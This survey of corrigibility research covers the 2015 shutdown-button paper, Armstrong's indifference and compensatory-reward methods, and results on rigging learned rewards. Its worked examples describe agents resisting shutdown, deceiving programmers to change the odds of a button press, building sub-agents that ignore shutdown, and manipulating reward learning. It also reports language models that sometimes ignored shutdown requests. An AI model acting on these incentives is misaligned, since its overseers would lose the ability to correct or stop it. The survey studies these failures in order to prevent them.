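# Armstrong's indifference methods and Holtman's corrigibility proofs, 2017–2021

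## What did the 2015 corrigibility paper try, and where did it fail?

Corrigibility is the property of an agent that does not resist when authorised people shut it down or change its goals. The term entered AI safety research with *Corrigibility* (2015), a short workshop paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI released the paper in October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014), and Soares presented it in Austin, Texas, the following January. The four imagined a machine with a single off button, listed five requirements for its behaviour, and looked for a goal that would meet all five, but did not find one. Between 2017 and 2021, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke reworked the method that had failed, and Koen Holtman, an independent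 researcher, published designs with proofs that he said closed the main gaps.

### Why an agent would guard its goal and its off switch

All of this work concerns agents that maximise expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For each available action, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest sum. For example, a bet that yields a utility of 20 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise has an expected utility of 6, so the agent will choose a certain utility of 10 over the bet.

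Much of the later work scores the agent step by step. A reward function R gives a number for each step from one state of the world to the next. A value function V gives the total future reward that the agent expects from a given state, with a discount factor γ (usually a little below 1) that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. In the notation of Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*,

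V(x) = max over actions a of Σ p(x, a, y) · (R(x, y) + γV(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible next states y, and p(x, a, y) is the probability that action a turns state x into state y. In words: the value of a state is the reward for the best next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads.

An agent that maximizes reward can have a reason to disable its off switch even if its reward function doesn't mention survival. Suppose an agent earns 10 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it runs forever, its value is 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. Now suppose people plan to switch it off after the current step. If the agent works as usual, it collects 10 and then nothing. If it spends the step disabling the switch, it collects nothing now, but its future rewards are worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* makes the same point with a paperclip-making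 machine, which resists being stopped because it would then make fewer paperclips. Writing a shutdown routine into the code doesn't help, since an agent that can edit its own code has the same reason to delete the routine.

A change of goal looks just as bad to the agent. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Corrigibility* gives the example of a stamp-collecting agent whose owners want it to collect bottle caps instead. Until the change takes effect, the agent ranks futures by how many stamps they contain, and the change leads to a future with fewer stamps.

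The scope of this reasoning is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals and damage another, such as respect for what people want, so we can't infer how it will behave until someone specifies the goals and their weights. This is a fair objection to the claim that all advanced systems will resist shutdown, but it has less force against the 2015 paper's engineering question, which assumes that the builders may have got the goal wrong.

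Current language models are not explicit utility maximisers, and the evidence from them is mixed. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven models by inserting shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases on the three sets of tasks, and the worst single result was 11.7%. Some carried on even after checking a signature that proved the request was genuine. In 12% to 26% of the non-compliant replies, depending on the set, the model put the task ahead of the request. But on the set with the most non-compliance, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious.

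### Armstrong's first version

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed making an agent indifferent to one event while leaving its goal unchanged. In his scenario, the builders of an AI surround it with explosives and keep someone at the detonator. If the AI stands to lose something in the explosion, it has to neutralize the explosives, the detonator or the person before it misbehaves. He argued that an indifferent AI would most likely skip that step, since a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail, and the builders could then destroy it.

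The method works by compensation. Let u be the agent's utility function and X a random event with outcomes 0 and 1, where X = 1 sets off the explosives. Sort the possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. Within a group, let U(E₁) be the average utility of the worlds where X = 1, and U(E₀) the average where X = 0. The new utility v equals u everywhere except in the worlds with X = 1, where

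v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

The average of v over those worlds is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀), the same as in the worlds where X = 0. This adjustment, called utility indifference, means the agent gains nothing by bringing about one outcome rather than the other. Nobody needs to understand what u rewards to make it.

Armstrong advised builders to use a quantum measurement for X, because its probability would stay constant and the agent could never become certain of the result beforehand. Such certainty would make the calculation divide zero by zero. He also warned that an agent that redesigns itself might not keep the adjustment.

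The choice of a quantum event for X mattered. In the online discussion *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a commenter tried to defeat the scheme with a lottery ticket. The agent buys a ticket and arranges to die if it loses. Survival then implies a win, and indifference makes death worth as much as survival, so the agent values the ticket as a sure win. Armstrong answered that the adjustment compares only worlds with the same history up to X. When the quantum device fires, the ticket has already lost, whichever way X comes out, so the agent is compensated only with the value of surviving as a loser. The commenter accepted this. But the reply works only if the agent cannot tie X to the lottery, and it could do so if X were a human pressing a button.

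### The five requirements and the two-step model

Soares and colleagues started from a broad idea of corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with correction, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports the damage, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it builds new systems.

"Corrigibility" aimed for an agent with no motive to resist shutdown, and it rejected two easier approaches. The first was to penalize the agent for deceiving its programmers or blocking the shutdown button. An agent that stood to gain from its programmers' false beliefs would then search for ways to mislead them that didn't meet the definition of deception, and the paper considered it unwise to run such a search even if it was expected to fail. The second was to make the agent uncertain about its goal. In the paper's example, the agent's goal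 is people's internal satisfaction, but it hasn't yet learned what produces it. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who wanted to switch it off to stop the drugging.

To study this in miniature they cut the problem down to a shutdown button and five requirements:

1. Shut down when someone presses the button.
2. Do not prevent a press.
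3. Do not press the button or otherwise cause a press.
4. Build sub-agents (other machines that act for the agent) and successor agents (its own later versions) only if these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise pursue the normal goal.

In the formal model, the agent takes a first action a₁, makes an observation o, and then takes a second action a₂. The programmers can press the button after a₁, and o includes whether they did. The agent has a probability for each observation given each first action, so it can foresee that some actions make a press more likely. The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal goal, U_N, is their first attempt at saying what they want, and they do not trust it. The shutdown goal, U_S, rewards a proper shutdown. The task is to combine the two into a single function U(a₁, o, a₂) whose maximiser meets the five requirements.

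The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to score the agent by U_N if the button isn't pressed and by U_S if it is. This gives the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed, unless the two cases happen to be worth about the same. Suppose the agent's normal work yields 10 and people press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can mislead the programmers to lower that probability to 0.1, but doing so reduces the yield of its work to 9. If a completed shutdown counts for 4, honest work is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and deception is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. In this example, the agent gains by deceiving the programmers whenever shutdown counts for less than 7.75. If it could instead raise the probability of a press to 0.9 with the same loss of yield, it would gain by doing so whenever shutdown counts for more than 10.25.

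Theorems 1 and 2 of the paper show that, for any manipulative action of this kind, a low enough or high enough shutdown value makes it worthwhile. In the example, the agent leaves the button alone when the shutdown value is between 7.75 and 10.25. The less the agent has to give up to manipulate the button, the more this safe range shrinks towards exactly 10, the yield of normal work. The problem isn't specific to buttons. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* uses a series of casino bets to explain that anyone who maximises expected value will sometimes accept a smaller payoff for better odds of the larger one.

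Programmers could try to set the shutdown value at 10 before they start the machine, but they may not know the right figure, and it will change. If the agent wins a lottery, normal operation becomes worth more than shutdown, and the agent starts to resist shutdown. If its prospects collapse, it starts looking for ways to get the button pressed.

### The correction term

The remedy was to let the compensation follow the agent's own expectations, in a variation on Armstrong's technique. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus a correction term that depends on its first action:

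f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁].

Here E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] is the normal utility that the agent expects if it takes a₁ and nobody presses the button. This part of the term makes up for what the agent loses through a press, which removes its motive to prevent one. The part with the minus sign subtracts whatever the agent expects to gain from shutting down, which removes its motive to cause a press.

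By the time the agent chooses its second action, f(a₁) is a fixed number. Adding a fixed number to every option changes no ranking, so after a press the agent chooses by U_S alone and shuts down (Theorem 3). Its first action follows from one line of algebra:

E[U | pressed; a₁] = E[U_S | pressed; a₁] + f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁].

If the button is not pressed, U equals U_N, so its expected value is also E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]. Since the expected value is the same in both cases, the probability of a press drops out of the calculation, and the agent picks whichever first action maximises E[U_N | not pressed; a₁].

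The agent will therefore not accept any loss in E[U_N | not pressed; a₁], however small, to change the probability that the button is pressed (Theorem 4). Until it observes whether the button has been pressed, it also acts exactly like an agent that pursues U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button (Theorem 5). The agent meets requirement 1, and it meets requirement 5 on a suitable reading of "otherwise". Requirements 2 and 3 also appear to follow from Theorem 4.

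### Three defects

It does not secure them, and requirement 4 fails outright. The design has these defects:

1. The agent bets as if a press cannot happen. It therefore has a motive to arrange presses that follow bad news and to block presses that follow good news.
2. The agent has no motive to keep shutdown behaviour in the successors and sub-agents it builds.
3. The design depends on a shutdown goal that the programmers must write correctly in advance.

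Soares and colleagues illustrated the betting defect with a coin and a mechanical arm. Heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth nothing, so an agent that only watches the toss expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] is then 10 rather than 5, so the agent builds the arm.

The fault is easier to see with worse odds, as in a variant that Holtman later ran in a simulator. A safe choice yields 10. A gamble yields 20 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, and the arm presses the button if the agent loses. The gamble's true expected value is 0.3 × 20 = 6, so a sensible agent takes the 10. The 2015 agent values the gamble at 20 because it considers only the case where the button isn't pressed, in which it has won.

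The agent estimates the odds correctly, but the compensation distorts how it values the gamble. When the agent loses, the arm presses the button, and the correction term raises the agent's expected score to the 20 that goes with an unpressed button. Winning and losing are then both worth 20, so the gamble would be worth 20 even if the chance of winning were one in a million. Without the arm, the gamble would be worth 6 to the agent and it would decline. It would even give up almost 10 of the prize to have the arm. Theorem 4 doesn't prevent this, because it rules out any sacrifice of E[U_N | not pressed; a₁], and the arm raises that quantity by making an unpressed button imply a win.

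An agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button can still get people to press it, by committing itself to do something destructive whenever events go badly by the standard of U_N. This breaks requirement 3. The opposite case may be more worrying. Because U_N is flawed, programmers may well want to shut the agent down just when things are going very well by that standard. The agent then has a motive to change the programmers so that they no longer react this way, which breaks requirement 2.

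Replacing the assumed probability of zero with another fixed number does not help. Arbital describes an agent that weighs its options as if the button always had a 25% chance of being pressed. Such an agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and treat the ticket as having a 75% chance of winning.

The defect involving successors and sub-agents comes from the other half of the correction term. For example, an agent writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button, but normal work would then yield 9.99 in U_N instead of 10. If the machines ignored the button, a press would lead to disaster, which U_S scores at −1,000, against 0 for a safe stop. The correction term is 9.99 − 0 = 9.99 with obedient machines and 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010 with disobedient ones. After a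 press, the agent therefore expects 0 + 9.99 = 9.99 with obedient machines and −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 with disobedient ones, so it builds the disobedient ones. In general, by Theorem 6, the agent prefers the action with the higher normal value, however small the advantage and however large the damage as measured by U_S.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates the same mechanism with a casino game. You divide $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin flip decides which box you receive. The attendant promises to adjust the amount in the blue box to match the red one. You therefore put all $100 in the red box, because the attendant will make up the difference in the blue one.

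This failure would be hard to patch within the design because it follows from one of the design's own requirements. An agent that pursued only U_N would spend nothing on obedient machines, so an agent that must act exactly like it until the button is pressed cannot spend anything on them either. Requirements 4 and 5 are therefore in tension, and Soares and colleagues admitted that they did not know how much time and effort an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. The amount cannot be unlimited, since the agent might then use up its resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. They noted that Armstrong's version of the technique, published in *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015), avoids this failure but still leads the agent to accept bad gambles.

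The method's dependence on U_S is a different kind of limitation. *Corrigibility* itself calls it unrealistic to assume that programmers can supply U_S, the shutdown goal. A program on a single computer can save its state and cut the power, but shutdown is harder to specify for an agent halfway through a construction project. If it abandons its machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first has to dismantle what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days after the shutdown button is pressed. An agent instructed to dispose of dangerous materials may find a way to satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. The correction term solves none of these problems, since it only balances U_S against U_N, whatever U_S rewards.

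### What the authors concluded

They were most hopeful about fixing the problem with the bets. An agent that arranges a press so that an unpressed button means good news resembles one that follows evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what it would indicate about the world. The philosopher David Lewis had criticised that theory in 1981 for recommending that people manage the news. They suggested that the agent instead reason counterfactually, asking what it would have gained if nobody had pressed the button and the coin had landed the same way. The gamble with the arm is then worth 6 again. They left the details to future work.

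The missing motive to preserve shutdown behaviour seemed harder to fix, because the compensating term that causes it is central to the balancing method. *Corrigibility* (2015) suggested that perhaps no simple combination of U_N and U_S would meet all five requirements, and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, but it had no replacement to offer. It did not prove that such a combination is impossible. Its theorems concern particular ways of combining two utility functions in a model with two actions, and it presented the button as a toy model, not a device to install. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) went further, stating that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all five requirements across a class of problems with, among other features, an action that shuts the agent down and one that rewrites its reward.

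MIRI kept working on the problem. *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, a recollection by someone who worked on the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a concerted attempt that included capable outsiders, some of whom thought specifying a corrigible mind in a toy environment could not be that hard. According to this account, MIRI's confidence that the problem is hard comes mainly from the intuitions gained in that attempt.

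## How did Armstrong and O'Rourke make a reward depend on an event the agent will not manipulate?

Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, revisited the family of techniques behind the 2015 correction term. He had helped devise several of them, each for one purpose, such as keeping an agent from dismantling an explosive fail-safe. Some combined several tools, which made it hard to see what each one did. The first version of the paper dates from December 2017. The fourth, from June 2018, was co-written with Xavier O'Rourke and applies the methods to a robot that hands out wristbands.

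The methods serve three aims. Event-dependent rewards make what the agent is rewarded for depend on an event, without giving the agent a reason to make that event more or less likely. Effective disbelief makes an agent act as if some event could never happen. Seamless transition makes an agent fully pursue one goal up to some moment and another goal afterwards, with no motive to hasten or resist the switch. This aim is the most directly relevant to the shutdown button, since the agent of 2015 should follow U_N until the button is pressed and U_S afterwards. It requires a corrective reward given at the switch, whereas the other two aims need only ordinary rewards, provided that the agent cannot affect the probability of the event.

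### Riggable and unriggable events

The setting is a world model, which is a partially observable Markov decision process (a standard model of decisions under uncertainty) without the reward. It consists of the states of the world, the agent's actions and observations, and three sets of probabilities: for the starting state, for the next state after each action, and for what the agent observes in each state. The agent has only its history h, the list of its observations and actions so far, and never sees the state itself. The interaction ends after n turns. A policy π is a rule that picks the next action from the history. A reward function assigns a number to each history, so a reward may depend on events from many turns ago.

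An event X enters the model through an indicator variable I_X, which assigns each complete history hₙ a number from 0 to 1, the probability that X happened in it. Earlier on, the agent's estimate depends on what it is going to do:

I_X(h, π) = Σ I_X(hₙ) · μ(hₙ | h, π).

The sum runs over all complete histories, and μ(hₙ | h, π) is the probability that history h will grow into hₙ if the agent follows π. The event is unriggable if this estimate is the same for every policy at every history, and riggable otherwise. Tomorrow's weather is unriggable for most agents. A decision that people make after watching the agent work is riggable. (The first version has "unbiasable" for unriggable; Armstrong notes the change of name in *reward function learning the value function*.)

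Armstrong assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities. If it doesn't, its beliefs matter more than the facts, because an agent that thinks it cannot affect an event has no motive to try.

### The robot with the wristbands

The robot meets attendees at an event where only mature people may drink. Half of the attendees are mature, but the robot sees only whether a person looks mature, which is accurate two times in three. It can give the person a wristband, withhold one, or inspect the person's ID, which shows whether they are mature but reduces the robot's reward by 1. A human then checks the ID with probability 1/100, and if the robot made a mistake with the wristband, the human corrects it and deducts 1 from the robot's reward. Finally, the robot decides whether to serve a drink. It gets a reward of 1 for serving someone with a wristband and −1 for serving someone without.

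Suppose the robot judges ages honestly. It gives a wristband to each person who looks mature. With probability 1/300, that person is immature and a human checks, so the robot pays the fine and sells nothing. Otherwise it earns 1. The expected reward is 299/300 − 1/300 = 298/300. A person who looks immature brings in nothing on average, because the rare fine for wrongly withholding a wristband is offset by a sale. Averaged over both kinds of attendee, the robot earns 149/300 per person.

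If the robot gives everyone a wristband, it still earns 298/300 from people who look mature, and it now earns 298/300 − 2/300 = 296/300 from people who look immature. The average is 99/100, about twice as much, so the robot does this. The designers wanted the wristband to record a judgement about age, but they also made a reward depend on it, and the robot controls who gets one.

### Compound rewards

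The direct way to make a reward depend on events is a weighted sum. If X₀, X₁ and so on are unriggable events of which at most one can happen, the compound reward is

R = I_X₀ · R₀ + I_X₁ · R₁ + …

The agent weights each reward by the current probability of the event it depends on. It may look for information about which event will occur, but it cannot shift the weights in its favor. The robot behaves well under this scheme if its reward for drinks depends on the attendee's maturity, which the robot cannot change, and not on the wristband.

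With a riggable event, the weights would depend on the agent's later actions, so the formula would no longer define a proper reward. Armstrong notes that Benja Fallenstein had found further problems even if this were allowed. Requiring an unriggable event is a serious restriction because the most obvious use for a compound reward is to let people change the agent's goal with a button. People should press that button in response to the agent's behavior, which makes the press riggable.

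### The policy counterfactual

When the event X is riggable, one remedy is to replace it with a hypothetical question: would X have happened if the agent had followed some fixed default policy π₀ from the start? The answer depends on the starting state of the world, which no action can change. For each starting state s, let I_X(π₀, s) be the probability of X if the agent follows π₀ from there. The substitute event Y then has the indicator

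I_Y(h) = Σ μ(s₀ = s | h) · I_X(π₀, s),

where the sum runs over the starting states and μ(s₀ = s | h) is the probability that the world started in s, given what the agent has seen. By acting, the agent can learn about the starting state, but it cannot expect to learn something in particular. Before any test, the average of its possible later estimates equals its present one. Y is therefore unriggable, and the agent can maximise the compound reward I_Y · R₁ + (1 − I_Y) · R₀.

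Suppose the robot's default policy is to inspect every ID. An attendee would then have a wristband exactly if they were mature, so I_Y is the robot's current probability that the attendee is mature. With a person who looks mature, the robot now expects a reward of 100/300 if it gives a wristband, 98/300 if it withholds one and −100/300 if it inspects the ID. With a person who looks immature, the same actions have expected rewards of −2/300, 0 and −200/300. The robot gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes are mature, and to nobody else.

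The method needs a sensible default policy. If the default were to hand out no wristbands, an attendee would have one only after a human check, and the robot would serve almost nobody. The method also needs a world model that is right about matters no observation can test. Suppose a person will later choose between two goals for the agent. In one model, a hidden fact about the starting state already settles the choice. In another, there is only one possible starting state and chance decides later, yet both models can predict exactly the same observations. With the first model, the agent can work out what the person would have chosen. With the second, I_Y stays at its initial value however much the agent observes.

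The most serious drawback is the loss of human control. Armstrong says that the method does not help people who want X to steer the agent, since the agent ignores how they respond to what it actually does. If the method were applied to a shutdown button, with inaction as the default policy, the agent would keep working when people pressed the button, because they would have had no reason to switch off a machine that did nothing.

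### The causal counterfactual

The causal counterfactual is meant to give that control back. X stays riggable, and the agent acts on whether X really happened, but its reward depends on two rarer events, here called A and B. A guarantees that X happens, and B guarantees that it doesn't. The conditions are:

- A and B are both unriggable.
- At every history, the probability of A is no higher than the lowest probability of X under any policy.
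- At every history, the probability of B is no higher than the lowest probability of not-X under any policy.

The agent maximises I_A · R₁ + I_B · R₀. Once X is certain, B is impossible and its term is zero, so the agent pursues only R₁. Likewise, the agent pursues only R₀ once X is certain not to happen. The proof in the fourth version also requires each reward to be independent of its auxiliary event. Otherwise the agent would tailor its behaviour to the unusual cases in which A or B occurs.

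For the robot, X is the event that the attendee has a wristband. A is a human check on a mature attendee, which always leaves the attendee with a wristband, and B is a check on an immature attendee, which always leaves the attendee without one. The robot affects neither the checks nor anyone's age. If it sees a wristband, it knows that B did not happen, so serving can only increase its reward. If it sees no wristband, it knows that A did not happen, so serving can only reduce its reward. The robot therefore serves only attendees who actually have wristbands, as the designers wanted.

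The robot also has no reason to hand out wristbands to increase sales. For a person who looks mature, the expected reward from drinks is 2/300 whether or not the robot gives a wristband, because only checked attendees count towards that reward and the human corrects any mistakes with them. The choice therefore depends only on the fines, which have an expected cost of 1/300 if the robot gives the wristband and 2/300 if it doesn't.

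The design depends on finding suitable events, and here the human checks happen to supply them. For a button, Armstrong proposed unobserved quantum events that very rarely press it automatically or block it. In nearly all cases people would decide whether to press the button and the agent would follow the result, but it would have no motive to influence them, because its reward counts only cases they cannot affect. He admitted that such an agent would prepare for odd contingencies. If both quantum events are equally likely, it prepares equally for both goals until the button determines which one it follows, even when people are plainly about to press.

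Armstrong's earlier survey, *All the indifference designs*, had recorded an objection to this approach from MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jessica Taylor. People behave differently when they press a button and it doesn't work than when they choose not to press it. After a failed press, they may try again or cut the power. An agent whose reward under the old goal counts only when something blocks the button therefore plans partly for a world where people are alarmed, and it may have reason to prepare against them.

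### Effective disbelief

An agent can also ignore an event without holding a false belief about it. Theorem 13 of the fourth version concerns an agent with reward R that acts as if an unriggable event X were impossible. It behaves exactly like an agent with accurate beliefs and the reward

R′ = I_X · c + (1 − I_X) · R,

where c is any constant. Whenever X happens, every course of action scores c, so the agent has nothing to plan for in those cases.

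To see why X must be unriggable, let p be its probability. The expected value of R′ is p · c + (1 − p) · E[R | not X]. If p is the same under every policy, the policy that maximizes this value also maximizes E[R | not X], so the agent acts as if it believed X would not happen. If the agent can change p, it may increase the expected value of R′ by doing so. For example, if c = 0 and R is positive, the agent gains by preventing X and therefore does not ignore it.

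Armstrong and O'Rourke make the robot disbelieve in the event that nobody checks the attendee's ID, so it acts as if a human will check every time, even though a human really checks only one time in a hundred. If a person looks mature, the robot then expects a reward of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 from giving a wristband, 0 from withholding one and −1/3 from inspecting the ID. If a person looks immature, it expects −1/3, 0 and −2/3. It therefore gives wristbands only to people who look mature, even though its reward for drinks still depends on the wristband.

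This works only while the robot can't influence or foresee the checks. If it knew in advance that nobody would check a particular attendee, every action would score c and it would have no reason to be honest. For the shutdown button, the method has the same limitation as a compound reward. The press must be unriggable, which it isn't if it responds to the agent's behavior.

### The theory of rigging

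*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) showed that unriggability is not enough to rule out manipulation. The paper, which Armstrong wrote with three researchers from the AI company DeepMind, deals with agents that learn what to maximise while they are already maximising it. A learning process assigns a probability to each candidate reward function, given a complete history. The process is unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidates weighted by those probabilities. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, connects this with the rule that someone who is really learning cannot expect beforehand that the evidence will move them in a chosen direction.

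The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to value and adopts the answer. The banker's reward function is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor's yields 1. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child picks a reward function by picking a parent. If the parents are sure to agree but the child doesn't know on what, the child learns a fact about the world by asking either one. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable, which is a stronger property than being unriggable. It means that the environment alone determines the probability of each reward function, and the agent can only learn about the environment.

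In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The process is unriggable because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is influenceable, because in a world where the parents disagree, no fact determines which reward function is right, and the child's choice of parent decides the career.

A game of chess illustrates the harm this can do. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its side loses. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

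The same gap allows the betting defect of 2015 to recur. In a variant of the coin and mechanical arm example, people will press the button with probability 0.5 whatever the coin shows, while the arm would press it on tails and block it on heads. If the agent has no other influence on the button, the probability of a press is 0.5 with or without the arm, so the press is unriggable. An agent that believes the button will not be pressed still builds the arm, because with the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads. To prevent such bets, the press has to be uninfluenceable.

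Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions. The matching process can be rather artificial. For the parents who answer independently, it requires an environment in which the right goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

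An agent with a riggable process can even accept a loss that is certain under all its candidate reward functions. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 under both reward functions, and the child knows that she will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields only 1, although asking her is worse by the standard of either career. An agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss. Every riggable process produces an agent that does if we replace its candidate reward functions with suitable others and keep its structure.

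To see these effects in learning agents, they built a small grid with money on one square, a stethoscope on another and the two parents on two more. Money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. The father stands nearer than the mother. Until it asks someone, the standard agent gives each career a weight of one half. A counterfactual agent's goal is instead whatever the mother would say if asked, and the experimenters scored both agents by that goal. They trained each agent 1,000 times in each setting with Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method.

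| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its true reward | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father and acts on his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, but unknown | Asks the father and acts on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

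In the "doctor" setting, the standard agent can predict the answer and avoids hearing it. It calculates its reward as 4.9, because the banker's reward keeps half the weight as long as the agent doesn't ask. When the mother is certain to answer "banker", the agent goes to ask her even though it could have predicted her answer, because only the spoken answer changes its goal.

The counterfactual agent applies the policy counterfactual to learning, and Armstrong and colleagues proved that this makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If the agent is instead told to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. The drawback is the same as before, since nothing people decide in response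 to the running agent affects which reward function it maximises.

Koen Holtman, in a comment under *Learning and manipulating learning*, called this mathematical approach most likely a dead end. A learning process might always settle on the same reward function, one that counts how often the human teacher smiles. The agent cannot influence which reward function it gets, so the process counts as uninfluenceable, but the agent has an incentive to drug the teacher. The example is sound but doesn't contradict the theorems, which protect only the choice of goal, not the people the agent affects in pursuing it. It still matters for corrigibility, because an agent with U_N fixed forever is uninfluenceable and resists shutdown.

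Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged a limit that bears even more directly on the button. If people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, that process will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want the safer properties therefore have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, yet corrigibility was supposed to cover the case where they got those decisions wrong.

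## How does a corrective reward let an agent's goal be changed without a fight?

In seamless transition, people change the agent's goal partway through its work, and at that moment the agent receives a corrective reward equal to whatever it loses by the change. If it would gain by the change, the corrective reward is negative and equal in size to the gain. The method doesn't depend on finding an event that the agent cannot influence.

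### From learning values to compensation

The method grew out of a problem with agents that learn their values while they work. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagined an agent that gives equal odds to the moral view that it should bake cakes and the view that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it knows that its programmers will answer "cake" if it asks them. If it asks, it will be sure that cakes are right and will bake one, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and values three deaths at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids the question.

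Armstrong worked out a condition that rules this out: no action may shift the agent's values in a direction the agent can predict, even given some further fact. But he did not know how to build an agent that meets this condition, so he turned to a cruder design in which the agent can foresee a change in its values but neither gains nor loses from it.

This agent pursues a utility function u until a signal tells it to pursue v. The signal passes through a random device that has a minute chance of blocking it for good. If the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

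v − E(v | signal passes) + E(u | signal blocked),

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. The two expectations work like the two halves of the correction term that Soares and colleagues used, so the agent acts only for u before the signal and only for v after it.

The agent does not plan for the coming change to its goal. Suppose it knows about the change and can gain either 5 under its current goal u beforehand or 8 under u afterwards. It waits for the 8 but never collects it, because by then it no longer cares about u. It would also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain under u now. Armstrong regarded this behavior as a feature of the design, since indifference requires it, but granted that it may be undesirable.

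Two years later, Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, described all the indifference results as one kind of payment. An agent that switches from reward R₀ and policy π₀ to reward R₁ and policy π₁ should receive

V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁),

where both values are the agent's own estimates. An agent that expects 10 from its old goal and 4 from its new one therefore receives 6.

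The formula also applies when the policy changes and the reward does not. *All the indifference designs* notes that this happens in Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Q-learning needs no corrective reward here because it values an action on the assumption that the best actions will follow, so an imposed action leaves the estimate unchanged. Sarsa, a related method that learns from the action the agent really takes next, does need a corrective reward. Armstrong gives it as the learning rate times the discount factor times the difference in value between the planned action and the imposed one. With a learning rate of 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9 and values of 10 and 2, the correction is 0.5 × 0.9 × 8 = 3.6.

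### The corrective reward

Suppose an agent's reward function is to change from R to R′ at a fixed time t. Simply rewarding the agent according to R until t and R′ afterwards would lead it to ignore anything R would reward after t and to use its early turns to prepare for R′. For example, a stamp collector due to switch to bottle caps tomorrow would order no stamps that arrive next week and would start hoarding caps today.

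To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke add a corrective reward, which the agent receives once, just after the change:

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π_A, h).

Here h is the history up to the change. V*(R, h) is the total reward under R that the agent would expect if it followed the best policy for R from then on. V(R′, π_A, h) is the total reward under R′ that it expects from its own policy, π_A. Both totals cover the whole interaction, including the turns before the change. The agent maximises the expected value of R′ + C.

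Theorem 17 of the paper's fourth version states that this agent acts optimally for R up to time t and optimally for R′ afterwards. The second half is immediate: once the agent has received C, it is a fixed number and cannot affect the ranking of later actions. For the first half, take the agent's expectation at some point before the change, averaging over the histories h that may have come about when the change arrives:

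E[R′ + C] = E[V(R′, π_A, h)] + E[V*(R, h)] − E[V(R′, π_A, h)] = E[V*(R, h)].

The first term on the right is the expected reward under R′, broken down by the history at the moment of change. It cancels against the last term, so R′ drops out. This leaves the reward under R that the agent would collect if it followed its own policy until the change and then switched to the best policy for R. The agent maximises this by acting optimally for R until the change.

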